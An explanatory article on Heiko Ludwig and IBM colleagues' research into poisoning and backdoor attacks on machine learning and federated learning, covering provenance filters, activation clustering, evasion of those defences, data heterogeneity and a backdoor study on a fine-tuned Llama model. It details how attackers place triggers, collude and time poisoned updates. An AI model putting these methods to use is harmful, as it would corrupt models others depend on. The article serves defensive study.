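# Heiko Ludwig and his IBM colleagues on poisoning and backdoors in federated learning

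## Who Heiko Ludwig is, and how federated learning can be poisoned

Heiko Ludwig is a computer scientist at IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California. He is known for work on federated learning, which trains one machine-learning model across many data holders, who keep their data and send a coordinator only updates to the model. Much of his earlier work dealt with software that must run across company boundaries. *Heiko Ludwig*, a bibliography of at least 116 papers from 1996 to 2024, includes a 1997 doctoral thesis on coordinating distributed working groups, followed by years of papers on workflows that pass between firms and on service-level agreements, the contracts that fix what a provider of computing services must deliver. According to his IBM Research staff page, *Heiko Ludwig*, he also represented IBM in the working group that published WS-Agreement, a standard for such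 contracts. Springer's page for *Federated Learning* (2022), a volume he edited with his IBM colleague Nathalie Baracaldo, lists him as coordinator of IBM's federated learning programme. He is now Senior Manager, Granite Data Platforms; Granite is IBM's family of language models.

Federated learning, too, is for organisations that want to cooperate without handing everything over. In *IBM Federated Learning*, the white paper for IBM's software framework, Ludwig, Baracaldo and colleagues (2020) give the examples of banks that work together against money laundering but will not share transaction records, and medical institutions that cannot share patient data. A single company may also be unable to pool its data, because its customer databases sit in countries that forbid moving the data abroad or because the data arrives too fast to copy to one place. Federated learning solves these problems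 by leaving the data where it is, but nobody can then check all of it, so a participant who wants to spoil the shared model or plant a backdoor in it is hard to catch.

### One round of training

In the white paper's notation, the training data D is split over n clients, P₁ to Pₙ, which it calls "parties". Client Pᵢ holds the data set Dᵢ and has no access to the others. A server, the aggregator, coordinates the training and has no access to any of the data sets. Each round has three steps.

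1. The aggregator applies a query function Q to the current shared model Mₜ and sends the resulting query, qₜ₊₁, to the clients. For a neural network the query contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. Each client runs a local training function L on the query and its own data, and returns an update: rᵢ = L(qₜ₊₁, Dᵢ). With a neural network, the client loads the weights it has received, trains on its own data for several passes, and sends back the changed weights.
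3. The aggregator puts the updates through a fusion function F, which combines them into the next shared model: Mₜ₊₁ = F(r₁, …, rₙ).

The cycle repeats until the model is accurate enough or the agreed number of rounds is over.

For neural networks, the usual fusion function is an average. Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 training examples, and one weight in the shared model is 0.50. After local training, the clients return 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 for that weight. A simple average gives (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.60. The more common rule, federated averaging (FedAvg), counts each client in proportion to its data, which gives (100 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.80) / 400 = 0.65. The aggregator does the same for every other weight in the network and sends out the result as the next query.

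Other kinds of model need different functions. To grow a decision tree, for instance, the aggregator has the clients count how many of their examples fall on each side of a possible split. It adds up the counts, picks the split that best separates the classes, and repeats the process for the next branch. The aggregator does most of the computing. IBM's framework, a Python library, keeps the fusion and local-training functions in separate modules so that researchers can swap in their own. IBM offered it free for non-commercial use, as Wynter, Baracaldo and colleagues noted in *Enterprise-Strength Federated Learning*, and built federated learning into its commercial data platform, IBM Cloud Pak for Data. The 2020 version already included several fusion rules meant to withstand bad updates, which suggests that its designers did not expect every client to be honest or working properly.

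### Two kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the training data, or in federated learning the updates, so that the trained model misbehaves. Basic averaging offers little protection. In the averaging example, if the third client returns 8.00 instead of the 0.80 that honest training would have given, the simple average jumps from 0.60 to 3.00 and the weighted one from 0.65 to 4.25. The client can also aim for a specific result. If it can guess that the other two will return 0.40 and 0.60, it can make the simple average exactly 1.00 by sending 2.00. Under FedAvg, the client doesn't even have to falsify the model weight, because it also reports its own number of examples. If it returns an honest 0.80 but claims 1,800 examples, the weighted average rises from 0.65 to 0.77.

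Attackers broadly want either to make the model worse or to have it work well except in cases they choose. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) make this standard distinction in *Curse or Redemption?*, a paper on how differences between clients' data affect backdoors.

The first sort of attacker wants to lower a model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues assumed such an attacker in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Ludwig's earliest paper on the subject. Their 2018 paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, supplied a motive. In its example, an environmental regulator puts sensors around factories and trains a model to learn which emissions harm the air. A factory manager who wants to hide one harmful chemical releases it next to the sensors on days when the air is likely to be very good.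 The model then fails to connect the chemical with pollution. Nobody has tampered with the sensors and every reading is correct, so checking that the sensors work would reveal nothing wrong.

The second kind of attack is a backdoor, which is poisoning that makes a model err only when an input carries a chosen mark, called the trigger. The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs, labelled the pictures as speed-limit signs and put them into the training set of a sign classifier. The trained network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs, but it read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, so a car that relied on it might drive through a junction without stopping.

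*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which Ludwig co-wrote, defines the same idea using a source class (stop signs), a target class (speed limits) and a function that adds the trigger to an input. The backdoor succeeds if the poisoned network assigns source-class inputs with the trigger to the target class. On every input without the trigger, it should give the same answer as a clean network.

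That last condition makes backdoors hard to find. People usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training, and Gu and colleagues assumed a buyer who does this and rejects any model below a set score. A backdoored model passes because the held-back examples contain no stickers. Cruder poisoning is easier to catch. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training that corrupted 10% of the data and made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and they point out that a validation set would expose it.

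The papers differ in how much they let the attacker do, so results from one setting may not hold in another. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the company that trains the model and has full control of the process. Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can alter some of the training examples and their labels but cannot change the training process. A hostile client in federated learning falls between the two. Zawad and colleagues assume that it controls its own data, its training settings and the weights it sends, and that it may work with other hostile clients. It does not control the aggregator or what honest clients do, and its update is one of many in the average.

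### What the aggregator cannot see

A company that has gathered all its training data on its own machines can inspect it. It can search for stop signs with the wrong label, or remove a suspicious batch and train again. Ludwig's two provenance papers and the activation-clustering paper describe systematic ways to do this. Zawad and colleagues rule out activation clustering for federated learning because it needs access to the training data.

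An aggregator has no such access, often for legal as much as technical reasons. If it could inspect a client's records whenever an update looked odd, the banks and hospitals would again be sharing the data they need to keep private. In some federations, clients also hide their individual updates, because these may reveal something about the data. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the aggregator compute the combined update without learning any single one. This protects honest clients, but it also hides a hostile client's update from the aggregator.

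Ludwig and colleagues also count the lack of a verification data set for testing the finished model among the basic difficulties of federated learning. Their framework gives the aggregator the option of loading test samples, but someone has to be able to supply them. Even then, as with *BadNets*, testing on clean samples would reveal a drop in accuracy but miss a backdoor.

So the aggregator has to judge clients by their updates, if it can see the updates at all. Distrusting any update that looks unlike the others would work well if the clients' data were IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning here that every client's examples are in effect random draws from the same pool. Honest updates would then resemble one another. Real clients seldom have such data. *LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on combining updates when some clients are hostile, gives the examples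 of hospitals, some of which treat more children and others more adults, and phones, where dog owners have more photographs of dogs and cat owners more of cats. Clients with non-IID, or heterogeneous, data may differ in what their examples look like, as the hospitals do, or in which classes they have, as the phones do.

The first challenge Varma and colleagues list for any defence is telling a malicious client from a benign one whose data happens to be different. Suppose a weight in the shared model is 0.50. A children's hospital trains on its patients and returns 0.30, an adult hospital returns 0.70, and both are honest. A hostile client then joins and sends 0.75. Its update is 0.05 from the adult hospital's, while the two honest hospitals are 0.40 apart. A rule that discards the update farthest from the rest would drop the children's hospital and keep the attacker, so the children's records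 would contribute nothing to the next shared model.

### Who wrote what

The bylines show who worked on each paper. Because the same IBM names recur from paper to paper, it would be easy to credit all of the research to Ludwig by mistake.

| Work | Year | Number of authors | Ludwig's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baracaldo and colleagues, on provenance | 2017 | 4 | third |
| Baracaldo and colleagues, on provenance for sensor data | 2018 | 5 | third |
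| Chen and colleagues, on activation clustering | 2018 | 8 | fourth |
| Ludwig and colleagues, on IBM's framework | 2020 | 24 | first |
| Zawad and colleagues, on data heterogeneity | 2021 | 8 | not an author |
| Varma and colleagues, on LEGATO | 2021 | 4 | not an author |
| *Federated Learning*, the Springer volume | 2022 | 2 editors | first editor |

Baracaldo is the only person who appears in every row. According to Springer's page, she also led the team that designed IBM's framework. She, Yi Zhou and Ali Anwar co-wrote the white paper and both 2021 papers. Kamala Varma, LEGATO's first author, was a University of Maryland student interning at Almaden. "Curse or Redemption?" has eight authors, of whom four were at IBM, three at the University of Nevada, Reno, and one at the University of Virginia.

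Ludwig did have ties to that last paper. It cites two of his publications, the one on activation clustering and TiFL (2020), a system that sorts federated clients into tiers. Six of the paper's eight authors had written TiFL with him, though that does not make the paper's conclusions his. His other work on poisoning includes a patent application, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), and a game about spotting backdoors that Dugan, Geyer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

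Syed Zawad, the first author of "Curse or Redemption?", later moved from Nevada to IBM Research and has since published with Ludwig again, on the data used to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade every example in two large public training sets. They built a mixture from the better examples that was 14% smaller than the smaller set and matched or beat both on key benchmarks. The same six people then studied preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that an independent scoring model agreed with the marked choice only 70 to 80% of the time in four of five public collections. Both papers are about poor data, not attacks, and their method requires reading each example, which a federated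 aggregator cannot do.

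## 2017 to 2018: finding poisoned data when the trainer can see it

Before they turned to federated learning, Ludwig and his colleagues worked on an easier form of the problem, in which one organisation holds all the training data but does not fully trust its sources, and wants to remove poisoned data before using the model. Ludwig co-wrote papers on two defences. The provenance filter, published in 2017 and extended in 2018, removes data from sources that make the model less accurate. Activation clustering, published in November 2018, looks for backdoors by examining the activations inside a trained network.

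### Judging data by its source

An older defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), trains a model with and without each training point. It rejects the point if the model does worse with it on a trusted set, a small collection of data known to be clean. But one point among thousands seldom makes much difference, and the method needs at least one training run per point.

In their 2017 paper, Baracaldo and colleagues check training data in groups. An attacker can usually reach only some of the sources, so poisoned points tend to come from the same sensor, Twitter account or credit card. To group the data, the trainer needs its provenance, a tamper-proof record of where each point came from. A sensor could sign its readings with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose signature no other device can forge, and a blockchain could store the records. The attacker may then still falsify readings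 and labels but cannot falsify where they came from.

If a trusted set is available, the filter checks each group in turn by training one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that group, then testing both on the trusted set. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, the filter permanently removes the group. This takes one retraining per group, so 1,000 points from ten devices require ten retrainings, compared with at least 1,000 for RONI.

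Trusted data costs money because somebody has to check it. The second version of the filter doesn't need trusted data and instead sets aside half of each source's data for evaluation. Some of the data set aside may be poisoned, so when the filter tests a source, it also leaves that source's points out of the evaluation data.

A small simulation in the 2017 paper shows why this matters. It has 200 honest points, each a number x labelled 1 or 0, and those above zero are mostly labelled 1. The attacker adds 10 points at x = 10 and 20 points at x = 1, all labelled 0. Half the data is used for training and half for evaluation. The model is a logistic regression, which here means choosing a cut-off and predicting 1 for everything above it. With the attacker's points in the data, the cut-off is 2.84. Without them it is −0.20, close to the true value of 0.

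If the attacker's points stay in the evaluation data, however, removing them from training lowers accuracy from 82% to 78%. The poisoned points at x = 1 carry the false label 0. The bad model, with its cut-off at 2.84, also predicts 0 there, which counts as correct, while the better model predicts 1, which counts as wrong. The filter would therefore keep the poison. When the suspect source is also removed from the evaluation data, accuracy rises from 82% to 93% and the filter catches the poison. Provenance is needed to identify which evaluation points to leave out.

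### How well the source filter worked

The 2017 experiments tested only the version with a trusted set. Baracaldo and colleagues compared it with Calibrated RONI, an improved form of the older method. They simulated the devices and used two published attacks on support vector machines, which classify data by drawing a boundary between two classes. The poisoned data came only from compromised devices, which sent nothing else. This setup suits a filter that evaluates each device's data as a whole, and an attacker who mixed good readings with bad ones might be harder to catch.

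The first attack involved ten honest devices and two compromised ones, and 200 of the 1,000 training points were poisoned. With no defence, the attack cut accuracy by about 20%. The filter needed 120 trusted points before it helped at all, and with 280 it came close to perfect detection. Calibrated RONI did badly at every size of trusted set. The second attack used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the model had to tell 4s from 0s. The filter helped a great deal with 90 trusted points and was nearly as good as perfect detection with 150, while Calibrated RONI needed 120 to improve on no defence. But the whole training set in that experiment had only 120 points, so someone with 120 clean examples could have trained on those instead.

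The filter could also make the model less accurate. With 50 data points per device and 10% of devices compromised, accuracy was 83.4% with the filter and 85.8% with no defence. False alarms are the likely cause, since each one discards all the data an honest device has sent.

In the 2018 extension, Baracaldo and colleagues added a calibration step to deal with this. In each of 20 trials, they measured how much accuracy changed when the model lost a batch of trusted data. They then flagged a device only if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With ten devices, 100 points from each and 300 trusted points, the filter still improved the model when seven devices were compromised. In the 2017 test with 100 points per device, neither method had helped once half the devices were compromised.

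Without a trusted set the filter is much weaker. It improved accuracy while less than 25% of the data was poisoned, and at 25% it did no better than no defence. (The paper's section on related work says that it still helps at 25%, but the results don't bear this out.)

The same version is also vulnerable to collusion. In another simulation, device A contributes 40 points at x = 5 and device B contributes 40 at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0, which moves the cut-off from 0 to 4.54. When the filter tests A, it removes A's points from the evaluation data but keeps B's. The model trained without A has a better cut-off, but it scores only 78%, against 89% for the full model, because its correct predictions for B's points are counted as errors. A therefore passes as honest. By placing its points a little further out, B can instead make an honest device look malicious.

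B's own points still look like ordinary poison, so the filter can catch B when it checks that device. Baracaldo and colleagues propose rechecking all the other devices, including those already flagged, each time the filter finds a bad one. With k devices, this raises the number of retrainings from the order of k to the order of k². For 100 devices, that could be thousands instead of a hundred. They suggest starting with the devices whose points lie nearest the shifted boundary, because colluders have to put their points there.

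IBM applied for a patent on the filter in July 2018. The inventors were Baracaldo, Chen, Ludwig and Evelyn Duesterwald, and the claims cover both versions of the filter and the calibration threshold. One claim, as published in January 2020, has the comparison backwards and treats a group as poisoned if the model trained with it does better than the one trained without it.

### Looking inside the network

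The provenance filter would probably miss a backdoor, because removing the poisoned source would hardly change the model's accuracy on clean examples. Any test that relies on that accuracy has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 filter, say that neither it nor RONI applies to backdoors. Both methods also require retraining the model too many times to be practical for a deep neural network.

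A poisoned network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first case, and those of a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. Their alternative, activation clustering, looks for this difference in six steps instead of measuring accuracy.

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before its answer.
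3. Sort these records by label, so that everything labelled "speed limit" is together.
4. Reduce each record to ten numbers with a technique called independent component analysis, because distances become less informative when points have a great many coordinates.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
6. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

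The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three methods and judged exclusionary reclassification the best. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. The score is l/p, where l is the number of examples classified under their given label and p is the number classified under the most common other label. If the score is below 1, the cluster counts as poison. In one test, the attacker had put 9s with a trigger into the class of 0s. The new network classified 90% of the suspect cluster as 9s and 1% as 0s, which gives a score of about 0.01. When the class was clean, the score was 15.18.

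A rule that needs less computation compares the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a digit class was poison, the smaller cluster held about 15% of the class. Clean classes split more evenly, at most 70 to 30. The third rule, which was the least reliable, uses the silhouette score, which is high when two clusters describe the data well. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, and some clean classes reached 0.11. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

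### The 2018 results and the repair

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in a corner of some images and labelled each altered image as the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images in the same way was only 58.6% accurate, so the method needed the network's activations. On LISA, a set of American traffic signs cut from dashboard video, the method was 100% accurate with 15% and 33% of the data poisoned. With 10% or less, the backdoor failed. The method was also 100% accurate on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative.

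A class may also split into two clusters without being poisoned, for instance because it contains several kinds of object. To test this, the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated poisoned from clean data with 99.9% accuracy. They attribute this to the network having to learn how the merged class differs from the others, but not how the digits within it differ from each other.

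The defender can then delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training on those examples alone. On an MNIST network trained with 33% poisoned data, the second method took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch on the full set. It reduced error rates from 31 to 35% to 1.6% or less in every class.

IBM released the method in its open-source security library, which *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes. The library can also display the images in each cluster, so that a person can check them before deleting anything. IBM also built games around this kind of inspection. In "Guess the Backdoor", players used activation clustering to work out the trigger, according to an O'Reilly conference programme (2019). In *The Design and Development of a Game to Study Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*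 (2021), Ashktorab, Dugan and ten colleagues, including Ludwig, described a game in which players upload their own pictures of possible trigger objects and try them on poisoned classifiers. They interviewed eight players and opened the game to 68 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They hoped such a game would help researchers collect a wide range of triggers from the public.

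### Attackers who know the defence

Chen and colleagues wrote that "at a first glance, there is no obvious way to circumvent the defense" and said the question needed further work. They reasoned that their attacker can't choose the network's design or settings, so the poison would have to produce activations like those of the target class whichever ones the trainer chose.

Activation clustering relies on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that this holds for a wide range of existing attacks. They then built attacks for which it fails, even though the attacker still controls only part of the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes the general point that every backdoor defence has to assume something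 about the data or the attack.

Attacks can get past activation clustering without being designed to. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is very small, such as a single pixel. In one comparison in *RPP* (2026), a paper on finding poison in imbalanced data sets, activation clustering caught 97.8% of the poison from BadNets, the sticker-style attack that Chen and colleagues had tested. It caught only 23.1% from WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, and 9.3% from Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct. In the Narcissus test it also flagged 26.7% of the clean examples. Other results for the method in the paper are far lower, some of them zero. Yet in the first comparison it caught 92% and 88% of the poison from two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to evade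 such defences, so those attacks evidently don't work equally well in every set-up.

The method can miss even a simple visible patch if there is enough poison. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested a version that flags the smaller cluster only if it makes up at most 35% of its class. On chest X-rays, it found at least 99.5% of the poison on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes, it found 92% when 1% of the training set was poisoned and 96% at 5%, but none at 10%. At 10%, the attacker had moved 5,000 poisoned photographs into a target class that started with 5,000, so half the class was poison and the smaller cluster was probably above the limit. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of the test images with the trigger. Tamang did not check whether the two clusters still separated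 poison from clean data, and did not try exclusionary reclassification, which has no size limit. On clean CIFAR-10 data, two of five runs falsely flagged about 3% of the images.

Results are even worse for models that write computer code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) examines poisoning without an explicit trigger in three such models. Depending on the settings, activation clustering either missed many poisoned samples or discarded much of the clean data.

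The 2018 figures are still sound for the attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, but those were among the easier ones. Such easy tests were common in the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and almost none against an attacker who knew about them. When they retested some of the defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance fell substantially.

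### Why neither filter carries over

In federated learning, an aggregator that can see individual updates knows which client sent each one, so it already has a kind of provenance. But to apply the 2017 filter, it would have to repeat the entire federated training without each client in turn, and it would still need clean data to compare the results on. The version of the filter that does without a trusted set needs half of every client's examples for evaluation, and the clients will not hand those over.

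The aggregator cannot run activation clustering either, because it has no training examples. The clients could run it on their own data, but honest clients have no poisoned data to find and a hostile one would not report its own. A hostile client can also train on clean data and then alter the weights before sending them, so neither filter would have any poisoned examples to remove.

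## 2021: how differences between clients' data affect backdoors

When nobody can inspect the training data, a backdoor's success depends on how the malicious updates combine with the honest ones, which in turn depends on how the clients' data differ. Zawad and colleagues, who did not include Ludwig, studied this in "Curse or Redemption?", presented at the AAAI conference in 2021. They first found that heterogeneous data made backdoors less successful, but revised their view after further experiments showed that attackers could regain much of that lost success and that heterogeneity made them harder to detect.

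### Three data sets and a heterogeneity index

Two of the data sets come from LEAF, a benchmark that divides its data among clients in a fairly realistic way. The researchers divided the third, CIFAR-10, themselves.

| Data set | Task | Classes | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten characters | 62 | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| Sent140 | Judge tweets positive or negative | 2 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
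| CIFAR-10 | Recognise objects in small photographs | 10 | 200 | 20 | 500 |

To control heterogeneity, the researchers capped the number of classes that any one client could hold. They turned the cap, c, into a heterogeneity index:

HI = 1 − (c − 1) / (Cmax − 1)

Cmax is the number of classes in the whole data set. For CIFAR-10, a cap of one class gives 1 − 0/9 = 1, the most heterogeneous case. A cap of five gives 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56, and a cap of ten, which is no cap, gives 0. Sent140 has two classes, so its index can only be 0 or 1 and cannot show a gradual trend.

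The index is a crude measure because it ignores proportions. If every client had 99 tweets of one kind and one of the other, the index would still be 0. But the researchers got the same pattern when they divided the data by Gaussian sampling, which doesn't rely on a cap.

### Why heterogeneous data seemed to help

In the first experiment, half the clients in each round were malicious, and they poisoned half of their examples. This is a severe test because defences that rely on an honest majority cannot work under these conditions. The researchers ran the experiment ten times at each level of heterogeneity, giving the malicious clients a different mix of classes each time. As the heterogeneity index rose, the median attack success rate fell and the results varied more, so an attacker would have found it harder to predict an attack's success.

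Zawad and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns. A client with only a few classes trains a model that responds very strongly to the features of those classes, and the trigger may be little more than noise in comparison. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the attack results and did not test it separately.

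They then held the honest clients' data fixed and tried 25 class mixes for the malicious clients. Attack success varied greatly between mixes. The heterogeneity index for Sent140 was 0 in this experiment, so an attacker's choice of data can matter even when the index indicates no heterogeneity.

Earlier studies had generally found that attacks improve with more malicious clients or more poisoned data. Zawad and colleagues varied both, along with the mix of classes in the malicious clients' data, and found no clear pattern on any of the three data sets. Two other attack methods gave the same result on the image data. Zawad and colleagues concluded that the class mix mattered more than the number of attackers or the amount of poisoned data. Because the mix was changing too, extra poisoned data might still help an attacker whose class mix stays the same.

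### Why it also helps attackers

The experiments so far assumed an attacker who spreads poisoned data evenly through local training and picks a mix of classes more or less at random. The next experiments dropped both assumptions.

On FEMNIST, the researchers kept the amount of poison the same and changed when a malicious client used it during local training. Poison had the most effect late in local training. They suggest that a model tends to forget an early trigger as it continues training on clean examples. Whether the attack came early or late in the federated training as a whole made little difference. In one test, an attack was highly effective when poison made up 0.2% of all the training data, about a tenth of what earlier studies had used. Late poison also stayed more effective as heterogeneity rose, so much of the protection seen in the first experiment came from the way the attackers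 had spread their poison.

Heterogeneity also weakens a common way of catching malicious clients, which is to measure the cosine similarity between sets of weights. This measure compares their directions and ignores their sizes. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers compared the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous shared model. As the index rose, honest clients' similarity fell, sometimes below that of the malicious clients. A filter that rejected the least similar updates would then reject honest clients first, like the children's hospital in the earlier example. The researchers plotted the similarities but did not run such a filter, so they could not say how many honest clients it would reject, though later studies have measured this.

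Their last finding explains why some class mixes had worked so much better than others. Attacks succeeded more often when the malicious clients' mix was close to that of the training data as a whole. They measured the gap with the chi-squared distance:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Eᵢ is the share of class i in all the training data, and Oᵢ is its share in the malicious data. Suppose half of all tweets are positive and half are negative. If the malicious clients' tweets have the same mix, the distance is 0. If 80% of their tweets are positive and 20% are negative, the distance is 0.3²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 = 0.36. If all of their tweets are positive, it is 0.5²/0.5 + 0.5²/0.5 = 1.

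The same distance means different things on different data sets. A distance of 1 is the maximum when there are two equal classes. With ten equal classes, malicious clients that hold five of them in equal amounts have a distance of 1, and those that hold a single class have a distance of 9.

Attack success fell as the distance grew, and an attack with a small distance could beat one with more poison and a larger distance. So choosing a good class mix is difficult only for attackers who don't know the overall mix, which makes that difficulty a weaker protection than it had seemed.

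### Studies that found the opposite

Later in 2021, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu reported in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* that backdoors became more successful as clients' data became less alike. Like most of the later studies, they divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly sets each client's share of each class. The smaller its parameter α, the more each client's data is concentrated in a few classes. As α fell from 1 to 0.25, attack success rose from 64% to 77% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 90% to 91% on CIFAR-10, where it had little room to rise.

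The two results probably don't conflict. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu had ten clients, one of them malicious, and always gave the malicious one 1,000 images drawn evenly from the full training set. Its class mix therefore stayed close to the overall one as the honest clients' mixes diverged, which favors the attacker by Zawad and colleagues' own measure. In Zawad and colleagues' first experiment, the malicious clients' data seems to have become more lopsided along with the honest clients'. Heterogeneity would then hurt the attack when it is among the attackers but help it when it is among honest clients. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that ordinary poisoning weakens as the compromised clients' data becomes more diverse, but that an attack can succeed with fewer compromised clients when honest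 updates are scattered.

The evidence is less clear for language models. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model across ten clients, up to four of them malicious, with backdoors that made it give negative answers. With plain averaging and no defence, the mean success rate of five attacks was 66% on IID data and 56% at α = 0.1, the most heterogeneous setting. Most of the fall came from one attack, which dropped from 50% to 6%. Another fell from 76% to 64%, and the other three changed by four points or less. *FedGraph* nevertheless concludes that heterogeneity "substantially amplifies" backdoors. Its text gives 61.82% as the figure for α = 0.1, but its table lists that number for α = 0.5, and the rates at both settings are below the IID rate.

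### The three proposed defences

Zawad and colleagues proposed and tested a defence for each of the three problems they had found. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Data set | Retraining on clean data: without / with | Minimum wait between selections: 10 / 20 / 50 rounds | Distance of false class mix from the true one: 0 / 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 96 / 21 | 87 / 16 / 14 | 91 / 45 / 33 / 24 |
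| CIFAR-10 | 76 / 26 | 83 / 23 / 11 | 84 / 33 / 23 / 18 |
| Sent140 | 100 / 36 | 100 / 20 / 20 | 100 / 20 / 10 / 10 |

The aggregator keeps a small, clean data set with a balanced sample of the classes and retrains each client's model on it before averaging. This weakens any trigger the model has just learned. Attack success fell sharply on all three data sets.

However, the clean data was equal to 10% of the whole data set. For CIFAR-10 that is about 5,000 photographs, as many as 20 average clients hold, and a federation may have no way to collect them. The method also requires a lot of computation. If the aggregator went through its 5,000 photographs once for each of the 20 clients in a round, it would process 100,000 examples, while the clients together would process 5,000 by going through their own data once. The researchers acknowledge that the aggregator also has to see each client's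 model separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

Zawad and colleagues don't report how the retraining affected accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a defence can stop a backdoor by damaging the model. When Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu tried a defence that reverses changes on which too few clients agree, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.25 fell from 72% to 57%. Zawad and colleagues also don't say how often a model with no backdoor would mistakenly put inputs with the trigger in the target class. Sent140 has only two classes, so such mistakes could account for a good part of the remaining 36%.

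Keeping clean data on the server does not guarantee protection either. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests defences for federated systems that detect network intrusions. At α = 0.1, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against FLTrust, another method that relies on clean data held by the server. A newer method reduced this to 48%, but no defence lowered the success rate of attacks with strong triggers, which stayed at about 95%.

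The aggregator can make each client wait a minimum number of rounds before taking part again, so that a trigger's effect on the model has time to fade. A wait of 20 rounds appears to work very well.

But the experiments have too few clients for such long waits. FEMNIST has 179 clients and uses 17 per round, so it runs out of fresh clients after about ten rounds. A 20-round wait would need 340 clients, and a 50-round wait 850. CIFAR-10, with 200 clients and 20 per round, also allows ten rounds. Sent140 allows five, and its training lasts only ten rounds, so a client that had to wait 20 would never be chosen again. The paper does not explain this. Perhaps fewer clients took part in each round, or only the malicious ones had to wait. If only the malicious ones waited, the shared model would have received fewer malicious updates, which could by itself explain the improvement. Ten rounds is the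 only wait in the table that FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 could manage with the stated numbers, and there attacks still succeeded 87% and 83% of the time, respectively.

The third defence hides the overall class mix by giving attackers a false one, because they do best when they copy the true mix. In the table, the attack becomes less effective as the false mix gets further from the true one.

According to the paper's main text, a false mix at a distance of about 0.8 cut average attack success from 80% to 46%. That doesn't fit the table, where attack success is no higher than 33% on any data set at a distance of 0.7 and no higher than 24% at 0.9. Both the text and the table show a drop in attack success, but its size is uncertain.

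The experiment also assumes that attackers believe what they are told. In many tasks they could guess the true mix of data fairly well. For example, they could guess that a handwriting data set contains similar numbers of each digit. They may also be able to infer what data the other clients have. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (2023) confirms, with different attacks, that success falls as heterogeneity rises. But when heterogeneity was extreme, attackers who inferred the missing kinds of data raised their success by 20 to 60%.

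### How heterogeneity affects defences

Later work strongly supports the warning about similarity checks. *MARS* (2025) compares existing defences at several values of α and finds that they generally get worse as heterogeneity rises. FLAME, a well-known defence, coped with an attack on near-IID data but failed completely on heterogeneous data. FLDetector was an exception and did worse on IID data.

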